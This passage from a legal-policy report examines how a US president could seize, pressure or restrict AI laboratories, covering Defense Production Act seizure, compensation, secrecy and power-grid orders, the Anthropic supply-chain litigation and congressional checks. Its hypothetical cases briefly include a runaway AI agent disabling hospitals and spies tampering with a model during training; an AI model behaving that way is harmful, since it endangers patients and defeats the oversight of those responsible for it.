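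It is harder to say what the government can order, because the clause covers articles but does not mention services. Chips are articles, but access to a model is a service. Title I of the Defense Production Act does mention services, which suggests that Congress names them when it means to include them. The government could ask for a copy of the weights on a drive and call the drive an article. But in 2015 a federal appeals court held in *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* that "articles" in a trade law meant physical goods, not digital files. The ruling concerned a different statute, but a laboratory would cite it.

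The mobilization law's word "products" helps the government more, since developers call their own models products. But the law allows the seizure of a "plant" for manufacturing arms or supplies, and people don't usually describe training a model as manufacturing. A government lawyer would argue that a data center turns electricity and data into something the armed forces need. That might persuade a judge during a war, but it would stretch the law's wording considerably.

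The $25 million threshold is also low for AI. Assuming an AI chip rents for $2 an hour, the 1.8 million chip-days needed for the hospital-security project in the earlier example of a rated order would cost $86.4 million (1.8 million × 24 × $2). The president would therefore have to notify the armed services committees of both chambers and wait 60 days. Long recesses do not count, and the end of a Congress interrupts the count, so if the notice were sent this December, the count would probably have to start again in January. The clause lets either chamber block the order during the wait, but that power is doubtful because of a 1983 Supreme Court decision against single-chamber vetoes.

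Taking possession would not give the government a working laboratory. Truman could rely on the steel companies' managers because they knew how to run the mills and had little reason to leave. AI researchers could resign and join a competitor, taking with them some of the knowledge that makes a laboratory productive. The model weights may also be stored in encrypted form on someone else's servers.

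The Selective Service clause also lets officials operate a seized facility only to produce the articles or materials the government requires. The clause is therefore a poor basis for seizing a data center to keep it shut down, for much the same reason that "allocating" chips to nobody is a doubtful use of Title I.

### What the government would owe

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Justice William Douglas wrote in the steel case that this applies even if the government keeps the property for only a week or a month. He concluded that only Congress can authorize a seizure or approve one afterward, because only Congress can raise the money to pay for it.

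Some advocates of public ownership oppose paying full compensation. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, calls for nationalizing the AI companies and giving their owners "$20 and bus fare". Congress could pass a law taking the companies, but it could not set a token price, because the Fifth Amendment requires it to pay just compensation. The confiscation power in IEEPA could not be used against an American company, since it covers only the property of foreigners involved in an attack.

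Setting a fair price would be difficult. Chips have a rental market, but a frontier model's weights do not, and their value can fall quickly when a competitor releases something better. If the government held a data center with 100,000 chips for 90 days, the rent at $2 per chip-hour would be $432 million. But if the laboratory had been using those chips to earn $1 billion a month from customers, it would ask for closer to $3 billion, minus the costs it saved, plus compensation for customers who never came back.

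A laboratory seeking compensation could cite *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949). The Army had taken over the company's laundry in Omaha during the Second World War, forcing it to suspend its business. The Supreme Court held that the government had to pay for the lost value of the customer relationships on the company's delivery routes, as well as rent for the plant. An AI company could make a similar claim for lost subscribers, though perhaps not for profits from a model it had yet to train.

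The difficulty of measuring such losses also helps a company that wants its property back. In 1952 the government argued that the steel companies did not need an injunction because they could sue for money later. Justice Black answered that their losses would be hard or impossible to measure, and that earlier cases cast doubt on whether owners could recover anything for an unlawful seizure. Both points would apply at least as strongly to a laboratory that lost three months in a close race.

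### Keeping AI research secret

A president might care more about what a laboratory's researchers know than about its buildings. In Case 3, the government might want to keep a new training method from the rival. Three existing secrecy systems could help, but each covers only part of the field.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government order an inventor to keep a patent application secret if publication would harm national security. An order lasts a year, and officials can renew it. During a declared national emergency, it stays in force until six months after the emergency ends. Inventors who disobey can lose their patent rights and go to prison for up to two years. But the orders cover only inventions in patent applications, so they would not apply to training methods that a laboratory keeps as trade secrets.

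The executive order that governs classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, or that someone produces for it. Officials could classify the results of research a laboratory does under a Pentagon contract, but not a method its staff had invented with the company's own money.

The Atomic Energy Act treats information about designing and making nuclear weapons as "restricted data" from the moment it is created, even if the creator is a private researcher who has never worked for the government. In 1979 the government used the act to get a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case after other publications printed similar information.

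If testers found that a model could give someone a workable nuclear bomb design, the Energy Department could plausibly argue that the answers contained restricted data and ask a judge to stop the model's release. That would give the government power over one dangerous ability, but it would not cover a model that was good at hacking hospitals or a more efficient way to train models.

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine whether Congress could build a similar system for AI research. They think the nuclear rules are a reasonable model, but conclude that agencies would need new legislation. They compare chips to fissile material and advances in algorithms to nuclear science.

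Nuclear weapons are an imperfect comparison for AI because a group that learned how a bomb works would still need plutonium or enriched uranium, which are very hard to get. Computing power can be rented, so a leaked training method could be useful to far more people. This makes secrecy more valuable for AI, but also harder to maintain.

Free speech is the main legal obstacle. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat a ban on publishing AI research as a prior restraint, an order that stops speech before it happens. Courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety, which is difficult to show when the danger depends on what somebody might build with the research in a year or two.

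The closest case Mark and Scher discuss involved encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged rules that required him to get a license before publishing an encryption program called Snuffle. A district court agreed that the software was speech, but the case never produced binding precedent, and the appeals court distinguished code that people can read from object code. On similar grounds, Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. If they are right, a president would have a better chance of keeping weights off the internet than of keeping a research paper out of a journal, provided that some statute covered the weights.

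Voluntary secrecy avoids most of these problems, and it has worked before. Mark and Scher recount how the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded colleagues to withhold findings about nuclear fission before US law covered such secrets. One unpublished result showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists, who had measured graphite's properties incorrectly, gave up on it and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough. Szilard's group was small and shared a fear of Nazi Germany. Today's AI laboratories employ thousands of people and compete with one another, but they already keep many of their best methods secret for commercial reasons.

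### Emergency orders over electricity

A data center cannot run without electricity. Section 202(c) of the 1935 Federal Power Act gives the energy secretary temporary control over how the electricity system operates in an emergency. The secretary can order power plants to run and utilities to deliver electricity, without a hearing or a declaration by the president. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) notes that the Trump administration's use of the section has raised questions about its future.

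During a winter storm in January 2026, the department used the section to let the Texas grid operator order data centers and other large customers to run their backup generators. The Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) describes this as a last resort, available just before or during the highest level of grid emergency. The order ran from January 24 until the night of January 27. It exempted generators that served critical needs, including defense sites, according to Click2Houston's *US Department of Energy issues emergency order for backup resources* (2026).

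Similar orders followed two days later for Duke Energy and PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 mostly eastern states. Wittenberg (2026), in *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators*, called the approach novel and noted that it could force data centers onto diesel power. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-06* applied directly to the backup generators as well as to PJM, so the department was claiming authority over equipment that belongs to electricity customers.

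These orders can come quickly. PJM asked for another on May 17, and the Department of Energy issued it the next day. The most recent one for PJM's data centers dates from October 12 (Department of Energy, *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders*, 2026). *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) reported that the order let PJM move "large-load customers" to backup power if needed.

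This power may not let the department cut off a laboratory's electricity. The 2026 orders would not shut a laboratory down, because a data center on backup generators keeps running. It might run out of fuel after a day or two without deliveries, but an order that forced a center to exhaust its supply would be unusual. The statute also concerns supplying electricity. It lets the secretary require "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission", none of which obviously covers cutting off one customer because officials fear what its computers are doing.

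The department could do more in a real shortage. If an attack had damaged the grid, the secretary could send the remaining power to hospitals first, which might leave a laboratory without electricity. The order would be lawful if hospitals needed the power. It would interrupt a training run only for as long as the shortage lasted, and the laboratory could then restart from a saved copy of its work. If the department invented or exaggerated a shortage to halt the run, the order could be challenged in court, although judges might hesitate to overrule the department during a blackout.

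Helping a laboratory get electricity is easier. In June, the department ordered a 465-megawatt coal unit near Orlando to keep running, partly to help serve data centers that might be built in Florida. Howland (2026), in *DOE orders OUC's 465-MW coal unit in Florida to continue running*, noted that the state faced only "normal risk" of a long-term shortage. If each AI chip and its cooling equipment need 1.5 kilowatts, the unit could power about 310,000 chips.

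The department counted customers that did not exist yet, which shows how loosely it interprets an emergency. A later secretary could cite the order to keep old plants open for a government AI project. But section 202(c) mainly helps the government get more from existing plants and lines. It does not pay for new ones, and its orders are temporary, although the department has renewed some repeatedly.

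### Buying a stake or signing a contract

Most of what a president would want from a laboratory is available without seizing it:

| Method | What the government needs | What it gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure | A statute that fits, and usually a company that has refused an order | Temporary possession of a facility | Staff can leave, and the final bill is unknown |
| Buying a stake | Legal authority, money and usually a willing seller | Votes and a share of the profits | A small stake gives little control |
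| Contract | Money and the company's agreement, or a rated order | Models, computing power or research | The company may reject some terms |

The Trump administration has shown more interest in acquiring stakes in AI companies than in seizing the companies. On June 5, 2026, Trump said the government might take shares in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). A month later, BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 percent of the company.

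A 5 percent shareholder cannot normally choose the chief executive or stop a training run. The government could negotiate special rights, such as a veto over selling the company to foreigners, but its control would come from the agreement more than from the shares. A stake would also give the government a financial interest in the company's growth, which is awkward if it has to decide whether to withdraw the company's main product.

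Free-market critics object to both government ownership and government control. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues that every major technological revolution brings calls for the state to manage or own the technology, and that AI is just the latest example. That history is a fair warning about exaggerated fears, but it is less persuasive in a specific emergency, when the government might need a particular data center for two weeks without wanting to own the industry.

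Contracts suit that sort of need best. The company keeps its staff and its other customers, and the government pays an agreed price instead of fighting over compensation for years. If the company refuses, officials can try to compel a contract under the Defense Production Act before they consider seizure. But a company may be willing to sell and still reject some of the terms, as Anthropic did.

### Seizure, secrecy and electricity in the three crises

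In Case 1, the domestic accident, neither seizure law applies, because no war is imminent and the developer has not refused a military order. A president who sent officials into the data center to switch off the agent would have to rely on inherent power. Clark's opinion offers some support, since Congress has set no procedure for stopping a runaway agent. Taking control of the machines only until the agent stopped would be far easier to defend than taking over the company.

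The government might not owe much for such a brief intervention. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court denied compensation to oil companies whose Manila facilities the Army had destroyed to keep them from the advancing Japanese. *Caltex* was a wartime case, but the government could argue that stopping an immediate danger differs from taking property for its own use.

Electricity orders would mainly help restore power. With power companies' networks down, the energy secretary could declare an emergency within hours, order working plants to run and direct their output toward hospitals. Cutting power to the developer's data center would be an unreliable way to stop the agent, because backup generators would start and copies might be running elsewhere.

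In Case 2, the foreign attack, the president could say that war was imminent and use the mobilization law without waiting 60 days. The likeliest orders would be for chips and network equipment, backed by the threat of seizure. A claim of inherent power would also be strongest in this case. Burton left open what a president may do about a threatened attack, and Jackson was willing to give the commander in chief the widest latitude against the outside world, though much less over industry at home.

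Seizing the laboratory whose model weights were stolen could make things worse if the engineers who understood the model resigned. Secrecy powers would help only in narrow cases, for instance if officials classified what their own investigators learned about the theft, or if the model could reveal nuclear weapons designs.

In Case 3, the foreign lead, a president might be tempted to merge the leading laboratories into a single government project. To use the mobilization law, the president would have to claim that war was imminent, which is hard to do when the evidence is a forecast about software. The Selective Service clause doesn't require that claim, but it covers only articles and materials for the military, and large orders have to wait. A merger would therefore need an act of Congress or the companies' consent.

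*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) analyzes such a national project. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors an international halt to frontier development. They think a project could apply safeguards centrally and keep dangerous abilities from spreading, but would carry a high risk of war and of losing control of the AI. The project would also have to keep its lead over other countries, and it could lose that lead if a hostile takeover drove researchers away. Offering contracts, shared computing power and reliable electricity would disrupt the work less, and the president could start arranging them the same week.

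## Pressure without a formal emergency: supply-chain bans and voluntary model review

A president can put heavy pressure on an AI developer without seizing anything or declaring an emergency. In 2026, the Trump administration did this by using procurement law, which governs what agencies may buy, to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. It also asked developers to let officials examine their most capable models before release. Both measures can make the consequences of defiance serious enough that a company changes its plans, though neither gives the government direct control of a model.

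### Two laws on untrustworthy suppliers

Congress wrote the first of the two supply-chain laws in 2010 because it feared that a globalized technology industry had left military systems open to attack. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions for applying it described the danger as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence, terrorists or "other hostile elements", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) sets out the terms of the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which gives agency heads a similar power.

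| | 2010 law (10 U.S.C. 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The defense secretary | The head of an agency |
| The risk | "An adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology in an agency's supply chain |
| Written findings | The ban is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
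| Notice | To Congress, explaining which milder measures the secretary considered | To the supplier, with a chance to respond first unless the need is urgent |
| Where a supplier can sue | A federal trial court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |

Under either law, an agency can stop buying from a supplier and stop its contractors from using that supplier for the agency's covered work. Officials cannot use these laws to fine the supplier, redesign its product or shut it down.

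### A ban announced before the paperwork

Hegseth had given Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. At 3:47 p.m. that day, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Agencies that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, would have six months to phase it out. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help.

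A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

Agencies began to comply that day. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for much of the government, suspended all Anthropic models on its shared AI service. The government's personnel office blocked Claude, and State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The following week, the agency that maintains nuclear weapons told its teams to pause work that used the company's models.

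The formal justification came afterward. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page risk assessment dated March 2. Hegseth signed the designation the next day under both laws. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### How far the ban could reach

Suppose a company writes flight software for the Pentagon and booking software for hotels, and uses Claude for both. Under the supply-chain laws, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of the flight software. Under Hegseth's post, the company would also have had to stop using Claude for the booking software or lose its military business.

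The government conceded in court that no statute authorized that wider boycott. But Hegseth never withdrew the post, and the Pentagon's lawyer would not agree to an injunction against it. Rita Lin, the judge in the California case, pointed out that the Pentagon could enforce the boycott quietly by denying new contracts to companies that ignored it.

Customers therefore had reason to react before the law was clear. Law firms warned military contractors to reconsider their ties with Anthropic, and more than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns. One partner, which had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, even though the FDA is a civilian agency. Anthropic estimated that the measures together would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue.

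### The government's case against an unreliable vendor

Anthropic trains Claude to follow a set of written principles, called a constitution, and to refuse some requests. The D.C. Circuit found that such restrictions had stopped Claude more than once from doing tasks that government users wanted. There had also been a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract terms prohibited Claude's use in a military operation abroad. A commander could reasonably worry about depending on a supplier that objects to some military work and shapes how the model behaves.

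The pace of AI development adds to the worry. When the appeals court heard the case in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said the military's next model mattered as much as its current one, because "AI three months from now will be totally different", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The Pentagon has to trust the supplier again each time it replaces a model. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported.

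The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, filed the only outside brief backing the government in that court. Its lawyer, Joel Thayer, argues that a company may decline the military's business but cannot embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

Anthropic's answer was mostly technical. It gave the California court evidence that it cannot see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government did not rebut that evidence. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new version before using it. One set of refusals had occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem.

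The government also changed its explanation of the danger during the case. In mid-March Michael said that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. The government later dropped that claim and argued instead that the company might secretly corrupt a future version. It conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, so its argument depended on distrust of the company.

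Distrust is a good reason to choose another supplier, and Anthropic had offered to help with the change. Lin wrote in March that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude", according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026).

The best argument for going further is that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude and still receive it inside a contractor's product. Lin replied that Michael's assessment had never mentioned this problem, and that ordinary rules already restrict subcontracts with companies the government has barred. But those rules exempt commercial off-the-shelf products, and a standard Claude subscription might qualify. The contractor problem therefore seems to justify a narrow ban better than the reason the Pentagon recorded at the time.

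### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic challenged the two designations separately on March 9. On March 26, Judge Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's boycott and the designation made under the 2010 law. She delayed the injunction for seven days and left the Pentagon free to change suppliers lawfully (Lin 2026).

On April 8, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation made under the 2018 law. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military technology during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

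On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim, without a trial. The appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25. The two laws differ, but the courts also drew opposite conclusions from much of the same evidence.

Free speech is the clearest example. Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding and had still won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The Pentagon acted against the company only when it refused a contract term. He concluded that the refusal, not the speech, had caused the ban. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the passage.

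Lin began with the fact that Anthropic's contract limits had been in place for two years, during which the government gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance and praised its work. But in early 2026 the dispute became public, and Michael assessed that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against protected speech.

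Lin's account better explains the form of the punishment, because a contract dispute can explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude but not why Hegseth told contractors to stop all business with Anthropic. Katsas's account better explains the narrower exclusion his court was reviewing, since the Pentagon had sought the disputed term for months and negotiations had just failed.

The courts also interpreted the definitions of risk differently. Lin read the 2010 law as covering covert sabotage by an adversary, which would exclude a company that openly insists on its terms. Katsas read the 2018 law more broadly, and on his reading a supplier's motive does not matter. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a commentary from a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, reports that he took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or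 controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow something.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the words around "manipulate", such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", showed that Congress had deceptive, hostile acts in mind. She warned that the majority's reading could cover any contractor willing to enforce limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. For example, it might cover a satellite company that refuses to let the military use its images for targeting. The Pentagon would still have to find that a ban was necessary and that no milder measure would work, but the appeals court was prepared to defer heavily to such judgments.

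The remaining disagreement was about warning the company. The 2018 law lets an agency act first and give notice later if the need is urgent, and Katsas found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond. The Pentagon upheld the designation while the appeal was pending, according to MLex's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*. Lin saw no urgency that could justify acting before giving notice under the 2010 law. Her view fits the facts better, because the Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for up to six months.

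Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his powers by ordering agencies to drop the company, because Anthropic had not shown which limit he crossed. But she ruled against most of the agencies that carried out the order, because they had joined in an unconstitutional punishment. A similar order would be much harder to challenge if the president gave a neutral reason and let each agency follow its normal procurement rules.

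### Where the dispute stands

The Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use for Defense Department work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Lin's ruling prevents the government from enforcing the wider boycott or Trump's order to the agencies. Anthropic can therefore sell Claude to military contractors for their civilian business but not for their Pentagon work.

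On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the September decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

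### Early access under Executive Order 14409

The administration also asked for cooperation. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models, called "covered models," for up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create any licensing requirement, which would have needed a statute.

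The administration did not publish the final framework and was still refusing to release information about it in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot check what the government tests for, what results would worry it, or whether it treats competing developers alike.

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used an export letter to force Anthropic's newest models offline. OpenAI later limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes from these events that the United States now licenses frontier models in practice.

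The argument is that a license essentially requires a company to get approval before it sells something and punishes it for selling without approval. The framework gives officials an early look and a chance to object, and export controls let them punish a company that ignores the objection. Kessler came close to making this connection at the July hearing, when he answered a question about the voluntary reviews by mentioning his bureau's export powers.

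Defenders of the framework can reply that a company can refuse to take part. It can release a model without official approval, the access period is limited to 30 days, and the order contains no penalty. A developer may also want to take part, since government testers might find a flaw that its own staff missed. OpenAI's agreement to limit GPT-5.6 does not prove that it acted out of fear. If officials openly punished a company for refusing, the order's wording would help the company in court.

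If a company refused to take part in voluntary model review, officials would be unlikely to give that as their reason for acting against it. Commerce could say that the company's model posed an unacceptable export risk, and the company would have to prove that its refusal was the real reason. For a developer with many foreign customers, the arrangement therefore works somewhat like a license. It is worse in one respect, because it lacks the published standards, deadlines and right of appeal that a formal licensing system would normally have.

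Voluntary review is also weaker than a license, because taking part does not protect a company from later government action. The government had reportedly tested and approved Anthropic's Fable 5 before Commerce acted against it. Companies have less reason to cooperate if they can still suddenly lose their products.

### How a threat works before a court rules

The supply-chain ban and the voluntary review both put pressure on a company because waiting for a judge is expensive. Suppose a new model would earn $10 million a day. Cooperating with a government review that delayed its release by five days would cost the company $50 million. If the company refused, officials might force the model off the market under a doubtful reading of some statute, and the company would lose $10 million a day while it waited for a judge to rule.

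The first injunction in Anthropic's case took effect 34 days after Trump's post. If the company in this example waited as long, the order would cost it $340 million, even if it was certain to win. It would do better to cooperate if it thought the chance of such an order was above about 15 percent ($50 million ÷ $340 million). That threshold would be lower if some customers never came back and higher if the review took longer.

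A weak legal basis reduces the government's leverage only if a court is likely to act quickly. Anthropic won its first injunction within weeks, but its exclusion under the 2018 law has lasted nine months, and a court may still find it unlawful. A vague ban can increase the government's leverage, because customers who don't know what it covers may drop more of a company's products than the law requires. Trade associations told Lin that their members faced a "compliance crisis" with no clear guidance.

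Threats also have limits. Anthropic kept its two restrictions on military use despite the risk of losing billions of dollars, and the public fight made it harder for either side to back down quietly. A threat loses credibility when everyone can see that carrying it out would hurt the government, and the government needed Anthropic. In April, weeks after calling the company an unacceptable threat, officials were discussing how to use its Mythos model for cyber defense.

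In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not suppress speech by pressuring a speaker's business partners, and Lin relied on that decision. The decision would help a developer less if officials pressed it to delay a model for safety reasons and did not mention its opinions.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). The director coordinates the country's intelligence agencies but has no general power to regulate American companies.

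The announcement could not give the task force new authority over developers, because only Congress can do that. But the task force can bring together the officials who already have such authority. If it decided that a model was too dangerous to release, Commerce could send an export letter and the Pentagon could threaten a supply-chain designation, though each department would still have to satisfy its own statute. Coordinating these threats through the task force could make them more credible, but also easier to challenge if its records showed that officials had chosen the punishment first and looked for a legal reason afterward.

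### Bans and voluntary review in the three crises

In Case 1, the domestic accident, the quickest step would be for officials to ask the developer to switch off its agent and hold back similar models. If the developer refused, they could threaten to cut it off from federal business.

A formal designation would do much less. Agencies could remove the agent from their own systems, including those in veterans' hospitals, but a private hospital could keep using it. It is also uncertain whether either law would apply, because both concern someone who might sabotage or manipulate a product, and the developer made a mistake. Katsas's reading makes the developer's motive irrelevant, but the government would still have to explain how an accident counts as manipulation.

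Case 2, the foreign attack, is closer to what Congress had in mind. Spies who could copy a model's weights might also have tampered with the next version during training. The Pentagon would have good grounds to exclude the laboratory's models until it had checked them, without accusing the laboratory of bad faith. It could also exclude foreign AI products that might carry hidden functions, and so punish foreign suppliers that sell to the government or its contractors. Early access could help officials check a new model's security before release, but neither exclusion nor early access would affect the stolen copy.

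In Case 3, the foreign lead, the government could use early access to learn what American models can do and prepare to use them sooner. Threatening a ban might also persuade laboratories to accept military terms they would otherwise refuse, as Hegseth tried to do in February. But both methods could slow the American side. A 30-day review delays a release by up to a month if the model is otherwise ready, and a ban on a leading laboratory deprives the military of a model it may need against the rival.

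## How courts and Congress can check these powers, and how fast

A president who acts in an AI crisis can expect at least a few weeks before anyone is likely to stop him, and how long depends largely on which statute he uses. Anthropic switched off two of its models within seven hours of receiving the Commerce Department's letter in June 2026. In its separate fight over the Pentagon's supply-chain ban, it waited 27 days for a judge's first ruling. Congress is even slower, having ended only one emergency by vote between 1976, when it passed the National Emergencies Act, and February 2025.

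### The vote to end an emergency

The National Emergencies Act originally let Congress end an emergency with a concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each chamber and does not go to the president. In 1983 the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress cannot undo executive decisions this way, because a measure that changes legal rights must go to the president for signature or veto. Two years later Congress amended the act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

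The border emergency that Trump declared on February 15, 2019, suggests that the change mattered in practice. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025), Senator Charles Mathias, who sponsored the change, had argued that it made little difference because a president at odds with Congress would produce an impasse under either procedure. The House voted 245–182 to end the border emergency and the Senate 59–41, which would have been enough under the original act. Trump vetoed the resolution on day 28, and on day 39 the House fell 38 votes short of an override. A second attempt that autumn failed in the same way. President Biden signed the only resolution that succeeded, which ended the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, three years after Trump declared it.

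Under the act, a committee has 15 days to report a resolution, the full chamber must vote within three days of that report, and the second chamber then follows the same schedule. But each chamber controls its own rules, and House majorities of both parties have suspended this timetable.

Trump based his tariffs on Canadian goods on a national emergency he declared over Canada. The Senate voted 51–48 to end the emergency in April 2025, as Monicken reported. It did so again that October, by 50–46, according to CBS News' *Senate approves Democratic resolution to block Trump's tariffs on Canada*. House leaders used a ban on such votes to keep the matter off the floor until three Republicans helped defeat an extension of the ban, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The House Votes to Rein in Trump's Canada Tariffs*. The House then voted 219–211 to end the emergency on February 11,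 2026, more than a year after Trump declared it. The Supreme Court struck down the tariffs nine days later.

The vote is also limited to powers that depend on a declared emergency. It could end the basis for new sanctions under IEEPA, but it would not affect an export letter, a rated order for compute or a supply-chain ban, because none of these needs a declaration. To stop one, Congress would have to pass ordinary legislation, which usually needs 60 votes in the Senate and which the president could still veto.

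### Yearly renewal and control of money

Under the National Emergencies Act, an emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president renews it during the preceding 90 days by notifying Congress and publishing a notice. Congress does not have to approve the renewal. The act also requires each chamber to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending the emergency, but this has rarely happened. The Congressional Research Service found that a Senate committee reviewed the Iran emergency twice in 1980, but it found no similar review after that until 2005.

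Congress's control of spending is a stronger check, but it limits efforts to accelerate AI more than efforts to restrain it. The president cannot build data centers, subsidize chip factories or pay for a seized laboratory on a large scale without appropriations, whereas an export letter costs almost nothing to write. Congress could forbid agencies to spend money enforcing a particular letter, but it would probably have to attach that ban to a funding bill and risk a government shutdown.

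Presidents can also use an emergency to get around Congress when it refuses a request. In 2019 Trump used the border emergency to redirect $3.6 billion in military construction money to a wall that Congress had declined to fund in full.

### Bills that would make emergencies lapse

The main reform proposal, the House of Representatives' *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), would end a declared emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it, reversing what now happens when Congress does nothing. Congress would also have to approve each power the president wanted to keep using. If it refused, the president could not declare another emergency over the same circumstances for the rest of the term. Each yearly renewal would also need Congress's approval.

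The bill would prevent a Senate filibuster by limiting debate to 4 hours on whether to take up the resolution and 10 hours on the resolution itself. Members could strike individual powers from the president's list. After an attack on hospitals, for example, they could approve emergency construction money and reject the power to control transportation. If an attack physically prevented Congress from meeting, the 30 days would start when it next convened.

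The bill's 30-day rule would not apply to emergencies that rely on a separate list of statutes. Earlier versions of the bill exempted certain emergencies under IEEPA, the declared-emergency law most likely to matter for AI. A similar exemption now would keep many sanctions outside the rule. The bill also does not address powers that need no declaration.

Representatives Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, and Steve Cohen, a Tennessee Democrat, reintroduced the bill on August 20. A version from the previous Congress cleared a House committee in September 2024 but went no further, and the current one will expire in early January unless Congress passes it. Senators Maria Cantwell and Charles Grassley have proposed a similar rule for tariffs, under which they would lapse after 60 days unless Congress approved them. Trump has threatened to veto the tariff bill, according to Roll Call's *Senate rejects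 resolution to stop tariffs in tie vote* (2025).

### Who can sue, and on what grounds

A plaintiff must show that the order caused a concrete injury that a court can remedy. A developer whose model goes offline can do this easily. A customer such as Legion LegalTech, which had built its platform on Fable 5, probably can too, although no court ruled on its case. A customer that wins might regain only its own access, because in 2025 the Supreme Court limited judges' power to protect people who have not sued. Foreign users would have more trouble, since foreigners abroad generally cannot claim rights under the US Constitution.

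It is much harder to sue the president for doing too little than for doing too much. A hospital disabled by an AI agent could sue the developer, but a judge would be very unlikely to order the president to use an emergency power.

Most lawsuits against agencies rely on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. It lets judges set aside a decision that is arbitrary, exceeds the agency's authority or skips a required procedure. Congress has limited its use against some of the powers a president might turn to:

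| Power | Ordinary review of an agency's order | What this means for a company |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | The 2018 act excludes it | The company must show a constitutional violation or a clear breach of the statute |
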